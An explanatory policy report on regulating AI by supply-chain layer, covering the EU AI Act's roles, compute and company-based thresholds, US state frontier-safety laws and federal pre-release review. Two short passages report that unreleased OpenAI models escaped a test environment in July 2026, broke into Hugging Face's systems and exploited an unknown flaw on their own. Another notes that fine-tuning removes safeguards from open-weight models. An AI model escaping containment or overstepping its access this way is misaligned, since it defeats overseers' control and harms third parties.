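# Regulating AI by layer: developers, distributors, deployers, hardware and conduct

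## Who makes up the AI supply chain, and what is a layer?

Regulating AI by layer means giving different legal duties to different parts of the AI supply chain, which runs from computer chips to the people who use AI products. Chip makers, data-centre operators and the companies that train AI models are near its start, and the businesses and individuals who use AI are near its end. A layer is a group of actors in the chain with the same function, such as the companies that rent out computing power. Lawmakers have at least one control point in each layer, meaning a place where a rule can stop, slow or reveal an activity.

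*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation "upstream" of another, and the second "downstream" of the first, if the first provides something that materially enables the second's work on AI. The terms are relative, so a company can be upstream of its customers and downstream of its suppliers. Some links also run in circles, as when a developer uses data from its users to improve the model it offers them. For this reason, the paper describes the chain as a network. It extracts relationships among about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping names that seldom appear, from news articles, press releases and company blogs dated November 2022 to October 2026. The search began from 36 large model providers, so coverage is densest around those companies, and it omits private deals.

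### From chip to user

Following one path through this network introduces the main actors. Suppose an online retailer has a chatbot that explains its refund policy to customers, an example from *Unpacking the AI Stack* (2025) by the software industry group BSA.

The AI supply chain begins with a company such as Nvidia or AMD, which designs a processor suited to AI. A manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, then makes the chip with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Very few firms can do any of this work. Compute providers install thousands of the chips in data centres and rent out access to them. The largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Data suppliers provide the other main input. Some collect text and images from the web, while others, such as Scale AI and Mercor, organise people to write and label examples.

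The developer is the organisation that uses chips and data to train the model. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of connected processing nodes arranged in layers (unrelated to the layers of the supply chain). The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, software runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The model's behaviour results from these weights, not from instructions written by programmers. When training ends, the developer has a set of files containing the weights. Anyone who has the files can run the model with ordinary software and sufficient hardware.

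Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data, so doubling both requires about four times the compute. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, uses a figure of 10^23 FLOP to help identify a "general-purpose" model, one that can do many different tasks. The model must also be able to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take a little over three years to reach 10^23. A thousand such chips, sharing the work perfectly, would take about 28 hours.

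Training compute leaves out the computing power a model uses when people run it. Yet according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from work done after the initial training and from extra computation at the time of use. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even so, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 active text models, up from 22.

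Developers first train a model in a long run called pre-training, which gives it its general abilities. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. This changes the model's weights. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. A software company could also fine-tune a model on the retailer's past conversations with customers, which would make the company a downstream modifier, someone who changes a model that another organisation trained. Giving a model the text of the refund policy along with each question is not fine-tuning, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

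### Hosted and open-weight release

Once the model works, the developer decides how to release it.

In a hosted release, the developer keeps the weights on servers that it owns or rents. Customers reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The retailer's chatbot sends a shopper's question to those servers and gets back an answer. Because every request goes through the servers, the developer can monitor use, refuse a customer, alter the model or switch it off. A customer who loses access has no copy of the model to use instead. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API without giving them the weights.

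In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's files for anyone to download. The retailer, or a company working for it, can then run the model on its own machines and change it without asking the developer. The developer can delete the files from its own page, but downloaded copies keep working. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, stresses that the developer cannot recall such a model and that users can get around its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people can run these models where nobody monitors them. It also says they have considerable research and commercial benefits, especially for organisations with fewer resources.

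Hosted and open-weight release can look alike to a customer, because a cloud company may run an open-weight model in its own data centre and sell access through an API. The difference is whether outsiders can obtain the weights, not where the model runs. If the company stops offering an open-weight model, its customers lose the service, but the weights remain in circulation and another company can offer the same model the next day.

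Developers often reach the businesses that build on their models through a distributor, which passes on a model or AI product that someone else made. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face store weights for download. Cloud companies offer catalogues of models from many developers, and app stores carry finished AI products.

### Integration and use

A model needs a shop's order records and refund policy to determine whether a shopper is due a refund. An integrator, a business that builds a product on another company's model, has to connect the model to those records, supply the policy and design the chat window. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes three common arrangements. An organisation may build the whole system in-house, build on another company's API, or have a supplier build or fine-tune a system for it. The retailer could in principle choose any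 of these, and its choice determines whether it or its supplier is the integrator.

A product can also draw on several supply chains at once. In one of Brown's examples, a company makes a tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer and adds a voice-recognition model bought from a second company, so that doctors can dictate comments. A hospital then buys the combined product.

When the retailer puts the chatbot on its website, it becomes a deployer, which is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its own work. The shopper who types a question is a user. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) add the recipient at the end of the chain, who experiences what an AI system does without taking part in producing it. A person whose loan application a bank screens with AI is a recipient.

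### Seven stages and five layers

There is no agreed number of layers. The OECD divides the market into five: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data, foundation models (its term for large general models) and applications. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, uses the same five. This division suits the study of competition, which looks at who sells what to whom. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a division for lawmakers, tracing the path from chips to harm caused by AI and identifying seven stages at which someone could intervene.

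A coarser division is convenient for writing rules. It has five layers: developers, distributors, deployers, hardware access and conduct. The table matches these layers to the seven stages.

| Stage in Curl and Rozenshtein | Examples | Corresponding layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip designers and manufacturers | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, ASML | Hardware access |
| 2. Cloud compute providers | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Hardware access |
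| 3. Data suppliers | Scale AI, Mercor, web scrapers | No separate layer; rules on training data can apply to developers |
| 4. Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI | Developers |
| 5. Application deployers | Character.AI, Cursor, HireVue | Deployers, which here include integrators |
| 6. Complementary and enabling platforms | Online marketplaces, TaskRabbit, social networks | Conduct |
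| 7. End users | Banks, hospitals, individuals | Deployers (organisations) and conduct (anyone) |
| No stage | Model hosting sites, app stores | Distributors |

The layers match the seven stages only loosely in places. Hardware access joins two stages because chip makers, who sell equipment, and compute providers, who rent it out, both control who gets computing power. Model distributors have no stage of their own. The platforms in stage 6 carry the results of AI use into the world, rather than the models themselves, for example when someone posts a fabricated video on a social network or orders chemicals through a marketplace. Rules for those platforms mostly concern what people do there, so they fit best under conduct.

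Conduct differs from the other layers because it is a target of rules and not a kind of company. A conduct rule forbids or limits an act, whoever made the tool. For example, a rule against publishing fake intimate images of real people can apply to a teenager, a business or an AI developer. Many conduct rules are older than AI. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a lawyer, who must check the citations in a court filing whether they came from a legal database or a language model. Calling conduct a layer therefore stretches the definition, but leaving it out would omit a way the law can act without regulating any part of the industry as such.

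The literature uses the word "deployer" in at least three ways. Curl and Rozenshtein apply it to companies that make AI products, and they count a bank or hospital that merely uses one as an end user. For Reed and colleagues, a deployer is an intermediary that adapts a model for a specific purpose before it reaches the user, and one supply chain may contain several. In EU law, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and this report calls the retailer a deployer in that sense. To keep the functions separate, BSA calls a company that builds a model into software an "integrator".

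### The roles in EU law

The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, assigns duties through a set of defined roles. Amendments made in 2026 left the definitions of these roles, in the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, unchanged. In simplified form they are:

- **Provider:** a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.
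- **Importer:** a person or company in the EU that places on the EU market an AI system carrying the name or trademark of someone established outside it.
- **Distributor:** anyone else in the supply chain, apart from the provider and importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market.
- **Deployer:** a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity.
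- **Authorised representative:** a person or company in the EU that has accepted a provider's written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations there.

The Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is something people can use, such as a chatbot, and usually contains a model. The definitions of importer and distributor mention only systems. A site that stores bare model weights is therefore not clearly a distributor under Article 3, although it is one in the ordinary sense and under the five layers.

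The roles for the refund chatbot might be as follows. An American developer that offers its model in the EU is the provider of the model. A software company in Dublin that builds the chatbot and sells it under its own name is the provider of the system. The retailer in Lyon that puts it on its website is the deployer. If the software company were in Toronto, a French firm that first brought the product to the EU market under the Canadian company's name would be the importer, and a reseller further down the supply chain would be a distributor. If the retailer built the chatbot itself on the developer's API and ran it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer. The shopper has no role, since the Act refers to users and affected persons but, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains in *Actors*, does not count them among its actors.

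Large companies often hold several roles. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power through Google Cloud, holds a vast store of YouTube videos, trains models at Google DeepMind and offers the Gemini chatbot to the public, so Curl and Rozenshtein place it in several of their stages. It also runs an app store that carries other companies' AI products. Google's duties depend on which role it is acting in. Under the EU definitions, it is a provider of both the Gemini models and the chatbot, and a deployer when its own staff use an AI system at work.

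## Why regulate several layers instead of the model alone?

A law could place all its AI duties on the companies that train models, and there are good reasons to start there. A regulator can keep track of a few dozen developers much more easily than of the many thousands of businesses that use their models. Developers also have the staff, the hardware and the knowledge of the training data to test a model before anyone else can use it.

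A correction to a model can reach many products at once. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that applications can inherit a security flaw from the model they run on, such as a weakness that lets users extract its training data. If 5,000 products relied on one hosted model with such a flaw, the developer could correct it once for all of them. Rules aimed only at the products would leave 5,000 businesses to find the flaw and work around it, most of them without access to the weights. Downloaded copies of the model would keep the flaw until someone replaced them.

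Some harm also happens before the developer passes a model to any other layer. News reports in Cen and colleagues' dataset describe a July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. No distributor, deployer or customer had received those models, so duties on any of them would have applied too late to prevent the break-in.

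Training compute is a convenient trigger for rules on developers. The policy researchers Toner and Fist, reporting on expert workshops held in 2023, noted that it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The most compute-intensive models then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold would exempt small developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) treats such a threshold as a first filter for models that deserve reporting duties and closer evaluation. The EU AI Act likewise presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of widespread harm from the most capable models, and gives its provider extra duties.

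### What model-level rules miss

In *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about safety can't be answered without knowing where and how a model will be used. They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The harmful content is in the file, which the model that wrote the email had no access to. A model that refused to write such messages would also have to refuse to write marketing and ordinary office emails. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards.

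Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it because a model cannot determine whether the person depicted has agreed. Many developers block all nudity anyway, since refusing every nude image hinders legitimate users much less than refusing every email would. The objection is therefore partly a matter of degree, because a model-level rule can work without context if society accepts losing the innocent uses along with the harmful ones.

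In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. The original essay was about models that mostly answered single requests. A model working as an agent may now be able to open the attachment or read the project files, which gives it more context than the essay assumed. An offender can still withhold that context by splitting the job into innocent-looking parts.

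EU law has faced a version of this problem. Legislators built the AI Act around systems in particular settings, then added a parallel regime for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations (CERRE, 2025). Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, finds a "regulatory blind spot" between the two. The Act recognises systemic risk in models, but the harm arises in systems, and a system outside the Act's list of high-risk uses may escape meaningful oversight. This criticism is narrower than an objection to model-only law, because the Act does regulate some systems. It suggests that rules at two layers are not enough if they can still leave a harmful product without meaningful oversight.

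A second difficulty is that a model's abilities can change after training ends. An integrator can let the model use more computing power on each question, for example by generating many answers and selecting the best. It can also connect the model to a web browser, a payment account or a private scientific database. A model that could only describe how to transfer money can, without further training, make the transfer once it is connected to a payment account. Developers test models with tools before release, but they cannot foresee every database or machine that a customer will connect. The integrator knows what it has added and can test the resulting system.

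Thresholds based on training compute also become less accurate as training methods change. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU Act, and more pre-training consistently produced more capable models. Pre-training still matters most, but developers now also rely heavily on training models to reason, examples written by other models, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). For example, a developer might train a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and use its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model might perform nearly as well on many tasks, but it would fall below the EU threshold if only its own training compute counted.

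A threshold can also miss every model in use when it takes effect. In July 2024 the AI developer Cohere (2024) observed that no deployed model met the criteria in a US executive order. The order set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Defenders could answer that the order was meant for future models, but it is harder to answer the objection that developers can deliberately stay below a threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to the way many people split large payments into smaller ones after the US required banks to report transactions above $10,000.

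These problems count against relying on compute alone, which its supporters mostly did not propose. Toner and Fist suggested adding test results, development cost or number of users as criteria. Carey explains that the EU Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and designate a model that falls below it. Another option is entity-based regulation, which places duties on a company because of features such as its research spending. However, Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators have probably relied on knowing which few companies to watch. Identifying those companies becomes harder as more companies produce advanced models.

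Publishing a model's weights limits model-level rules more fundamentally, because the developer cannot recall or monitor copies. A duty to suspend a dangerous customer has no effect on anyone who already has the files, whether through publication or theft. This makes testing before publication more important. Afterwards, a hosting site, a compute provider, or whoever controls the place where the harm would occur has to act instead.

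How much this matters depends on what the published model adds to the tools offenders already have. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open-weight models added little risk in automatically discovering software flaws, but substantial risk in making intimate images without consent. The first judgement no longer reflects what models can do, because the OpenAI models in the July 2026 incident found and used a previously unknown flaw by themselves.

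### How much protection do extra layers add?

Several layers can stop more misuse than one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer, a deployer and an email provider each stop 70% of the phishing attempts that reach them, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. Of 1,000 attempts, 300 get past the developer, 90 of those get past the deployer, and 27 of those, or 2.7% of the original attempts, get past the email provider.

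An offender who runs copied weights on a private machine avoids the developer's and deployer's controls. Only the email provider can still block the attempts, and 30% get through. Even a few such offenders raise the total number of successes. If they make 100 of the 1,000 attempts, they succeed 30 times, while the other 900 attempts produce about 24 successes.

An offender can also try repeatedly. If each try is independent, an offender facing all three layers needs about 25 tries for an even chance of at least one success, compared with about two for an offender facing one layer.

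In practice, layers are seldom independent. A disguised request that gets past the developer's filter may well get past the deployer's, especially if both bought the same software. If all three layers miss exactly the same attempts, together they stop no more than one layer would alone. A second layer therefore adds most when it checks something the first does not. For example, a developer can check an account's history of requests, and an email provider can check where a link leads.

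### Three tests for choosing a layer

Regulators don't need a rule at every layer for every harm. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss seven factors in the design of AI policy, three of which are directly relevant to the choice of layer.

Rules near the start of the supply chain affect good and bad uses alike, because chips and general-purpose models serve both. For example, a limit on chip exports can slow medical research as much as weapons development. Such rules suit harms that people can recognise without knowing much about the circumstances. Rules near the end of the chain can target one use and leave the rest alone, but someone has to monitor individual uses, and the businesses best placed to do so may lack the money or the incentive.

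The choice of layer also depends on whether anyone can enforce the rule. A court needs a defendant it can identify and reach. A regulator must be able to observe compliance and have the legal authority, expertise and budget to act. Citing research on crime, Curl and Rozenshtein add that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. A modest duty that officials can check, such as submitting a model for review before release, may therefore achieve more than a heavy fine for conduct they rarely detect.

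The remaining test is cost. Under a principle of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, responsibility should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. People often dispute which party that is. If a chatbot gives false medical advice, the developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest starting with developers and deployers for unpredictable failures, and with users for deliberate misuse.

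The bluntness test counts against using rules on chips or on what models may write to stop phishing, because a phishing email looks like any other. It is hard to enforce the law against the sender, who may be anonymous or abroad. Email providers are easier to reach, and they can scan attachments and block known harmful links, whether a person or a model wrote the message. They have done this for decades, which also makes them strong candidates for cheapest avoider. The developer of a hosted model can help by looking for suspicious accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than judging single requests, because an account may have made hundreds of them. Fraud law still applies to the sender, but alone it would leave most victims unprotected.

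The tests lead to a different conclusion for a request about making a pathogen more dangerous. Context still matters, because a detailed answer about virology could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. But the possible harm is enormous and irreversible, which can justify a blunter rule. A developer could decline the most sensitive requests by default and answer them for laboratories whose identity it has verified. Punishment after an attack would come too late and might not deter the attacker, so enforcement has to focus on parties that a regulator can reach beforehand, including developers and the companies that sell biological materials and laboratory equipment.

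Cost does not single out either the developer or the supplier as the one to regulate. The developer can stop its model from providing the knowledge an attacker needs, and the supplier can check who is buying the materials. Narayanan and Kapoor stressed in 2024 that much of the relevant information was already online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Models are far more capable now and may help with more of those steps, which strengthens the case for a duty on developers. But the supplier's check still works if the attacker is using a copied model with its safeguards removed.

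A biased hiring tool is nearly the reverse of the pathogen case. The bias shows up in who gets an interview, and a general-purpose model has no interview records to inspect. Even with those records, a regulator must decide what to measure. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which cannot all be met at once. A regulator can choose among them for one kind of decision but would struggle to do so for all models. Enforcement is also comparatively easy, because employers are easy to identify and locate, and usually already have a regulator that handles discrimination.

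Either the employer or the vendor of a hiring tool could be the one best placed to prevent bias. The employer sees the results and can stop using the tool. But a small employer with a handful of vacancies could never detect a statistical pattern of bias, while a vendor with hundreds of customers could find it and correct the tool for all of them. It therefore makes sense to place duties on both the employer and the vendor. A rule on the model's developer would add little unless the bias came from the model itself.

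### Where is the supply chain concentrated enough to police?

The enforcement test depends partly on the number of companies, since a regulator can watch 20 more closely than 20,000. Cen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on where activity is concentrated. For each model provider on their starting list, their software searched Google month by month for news of partnerships, investments and similar deals. A language model then read each of the more than 13,000 resulting documents twice and recorded which organisations were linked, how, and in which direction. After cleaning, the network had 37,472 links, with repeated reports of the same kind of link counted once a month. The researchers tried to check 50 random records by hand. They fully confirmed 45, found an error in one and could not verify the other four.

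To measure concentration, they kept only established links between companies and calculated each company's share of those links. They then squared the shares and added them up to get the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure in competition policy. Dividing 1 by this index gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration. For example, four companies with a quarter of the links each have an index of 0.25, and 1 divided by 0.25 is 4.

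| Part of the supply chain | Companies in the data | Share of links held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing power | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| All company links | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |

Chips and computing power are the most concentrated, followed by models. The researchers also sorted the network into clusters of closely connected organisations and counted each organisation's partners in other clusters. In chips and computing power, Nvidia had 165 such partners and AMD, in second place, had 48. The leading model companies were closer together, with 213 for OpenAI, 177 for Google and 168 for Anthropic. A rule on a single chip designer could therefore affect much of the hardware market, while a comparable rule on models would have to cover several developers.

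These are counts of publicly reported relationships, not market shares, and they are skewed towards model providers and companies that attract more press. The researchers expect shares based on revenue to show even greater concentration. For hardware, the market figures in Curl and Rozenshtein also show concentration. Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, and ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. The comparison doesn't separately cover applications or the ordinary businesses that use AI, so it cannot show how scattered the deployer layer is.

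The evidence on whether concentration is rising is mixed. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is, because the share held by the top 10% and a second measure of inequality have both grown since late 2023. But they also report that the equivalent number of equal-sized companies has risen, which indicates less concentration.

The layers that are easiest to police are also the ones where rules are least able to target specific harms. A government can closely supervise a few chip companies and still not know whether an employer's software rejects qualified applicants.

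### The case against layering

Every extra layer of rules costs money, and the same product may have to satisfy several layers. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a health chatbot that could be subject to overlapping or conflicting requirements from different agencies because it answers questions about both insurance and medical care. Each layer also needs officials to supervise it. They argue that a rule nobody enforces can be worse than none, because it gives an illusion of oversight and burdens only the companies that comply.

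Compliance costs tend to favour large firms. A new duty that costs €200,000 a year to meet (an invented figure) would take up 20% of revenue at a company with sales of €1 million, but 0.02% at one with sales of €1 billion. Regulating several layers may add to this advantage, because a company like Google, which works in several of them, can settle many questions that arise between layers internally, while a small integrator has to obtain documents and assurances from each supplier.

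Lawmakers can reduce this burden by exempting small firms from some duties and by letting firms use one set of documents to comply with several rules. Vague law also causes problems. *Regulating emerging technologies*, a study of how the EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose models, found that smaller firms preferred legal certainty, while larger and more influential developers often preferred uncertainty. This finding concerns what companies wanted from one code and does not show that detailed rules are cheap to follow, but it suggests that small firms may benefit from clear duties at each layer, even when they would prefer fewer of them.

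The most serious objection to regulating several layers is that when many companies share responsibility, none of them may take it. Cen and colleagues cite interviews with software engineers who took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. They also note that companies often cannot see beyond their direct suppliers and customers. A developer may assume the deployer will catch a problem, while the deployer assumes the developer has already tested for it.

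A model-only law would make responsibility clearer in theory, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is one reason the idea remains popular. If safety were a property of models, a company would be liable only when its model failed a guarantee. But that clarity would come from ignoring harms that the developer cannot prevent. The alternative is to give each layer a specific task and have liability rules settle who pays when something goes wrong. The hiring tool's vendor could be required to test for bias across all its customers, and the employer could be required to keep records of whom the tool rejected. Neither could excuse its own failure by pointing to the other's duty.

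## What can the law require of developers?

A law on AI developers must first settle which developers it covers. Its trigger, the condition that brings a developer within the law, can be a feature of a model, such as its training compute, or of a company, such as its research spending. This choice also affects what the law can require. Duties tied to a model mostly concern that model, while duties tied to a company can also cover its security, staff and unreleased work.

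### The EU's model trigger

The EU AI Act places basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as only an indication that a model is general-purpose. For example, a model trained with ten times that much compute does not count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

A provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also tell integrators enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to use it properly, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the weights under a free and open-source licence has to meet only the copyright and training-data summary requirements.

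This exemption does not cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, though it can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A company that modifies another organisation's model usually becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

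These duties took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months, which is too short to judge how it will use them.

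### A trigger based on the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, should apply to large developers rather than particular models, partly because compute has become a poor guide to ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

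Compute is also hard to count. When a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, some work is repeated, and legislators must decide whether to count it twice. They must also decide whether to include the compute one model uses to write training examples for another. Two states that answered these questions differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Other dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from the properties of its models. A foreign government could steal a training method from a careless developer, or an employee could sabotage the developer's security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous. American law accordingly regulates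 drugs individually but regulates much of banking by institution.

Company-level rules also avoid the need to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Developers change their models constantly, and a duty to report on every new model could cover trivial changes or leave out important ones. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer might report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its models, and report major decisions in between.

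Their illustrative trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems.

A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. This is convincing for large American companies with audited accounts, but less so for a foreign developer whose finances the regulator can't inspect. The law would also have to define which research spending counts, since Google and Nvidia do many kinds of research. The definition matters mainly near the threshold, because a company that spends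 $5 billion on training general models would be covered whichever one was chosen.

The objection that a small firm could build a dangerous model is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the largest developers, and admit they have no very good answer for smaller ones. They suggest a separate set of company rules if there are few risky firms, and heavy investment in protecting infrastructure if there are many. The EU can partly address this problem by designating models below its compute threshold, if the Commission learns of them in time.

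### Three state laws with a mixed trigger

California, New York and Illinois combine the two triggers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to KPMG, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the Illinois provisions on safety frameworks and audits take effect later.

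All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have trained such a model and, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In California, smaller developers of frontier models must still publish a report when they release one and notify the state of serious incidents.

The table applies three triggers to four invented developers.

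| Developer | EU AI Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $3 billion on research; revenue $5 billion; largest model 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Basic and systemic-risk duties | Covered | All duties |
| Same spending and revenue; largest model 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model | Covered | Not covered |
| Spends $400 million; revenue $50 million; largest model 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Basic and systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Some duties |
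| Spends $20 million; distilled model of 10^24 FLOP | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model | Not covered | Not covered |

The state laws mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In California, the framework must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, which results lead to extra safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from its internal use of models. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as help with making a biological weapon. The laws also require reports on new models and serious incidents, and they protect employees who raise concerns.

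Each developer writes its own framework, so it largely decides what it must do. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that these laws do not guarantee an adequate framework. A developer could comply with the law by setting an easy test and passing it. Still, the laws let a state enforce promises that companies used to make voluntarily. If a developer in California weakens its framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

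Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. As the law firm Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines compliance with the Act. An audit can reveal that a developer ignores its own framework, but it doesn't necessarily establish whether the framework is good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the federal government to set minimum standards for frameworks and judge whether each one meets them.

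California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Illinois and New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, Greenberg Traurig notes, so people who suffer harm cannot sue under it. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU maximum would be $300 million, or 3%. The state fines may therefore matter less to such a company than the publicity from a violation and the evidence it would give other claimants.

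California, New York and Illinois can have considerable influence on the whole country, because a developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

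### Federal law and attempts to override the states

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* cited a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing. Members have since introduced other bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, considered federal legislation unlikely in the near term.

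The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws, but an executive order alone cannot repeal them. In December 2025 the president signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts that the administration sent Congress recommendations for a single federal approach in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observed that the president's June order on frontier models did not mention overriding state law.

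Supporters of a federal override argue that developers shouldn't have to follow many conflicting state laws. This argument has weakened for frontier safety, because the three laws are so similar. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a compromise in which a developer that complied with federal law would satisfy any state requirement that was no stricter, but states could still impose stricter ones. The proposed federal law would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

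### The US government's pre-release review

The federal government began reviewing models before release without a new statute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs officials to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

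Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, annotated the order in *Noteworthy* (2026). James Sanders noted that it addresses cyberattacks but not biological weapons, and that it applies only to models a company plans to release. A developer can use a dangerous model internally without any review, and the order may encourage this. Sanders also thought that a classified test gives officials more freedom in choosing which models to cover, but that the public has to trust their choices.

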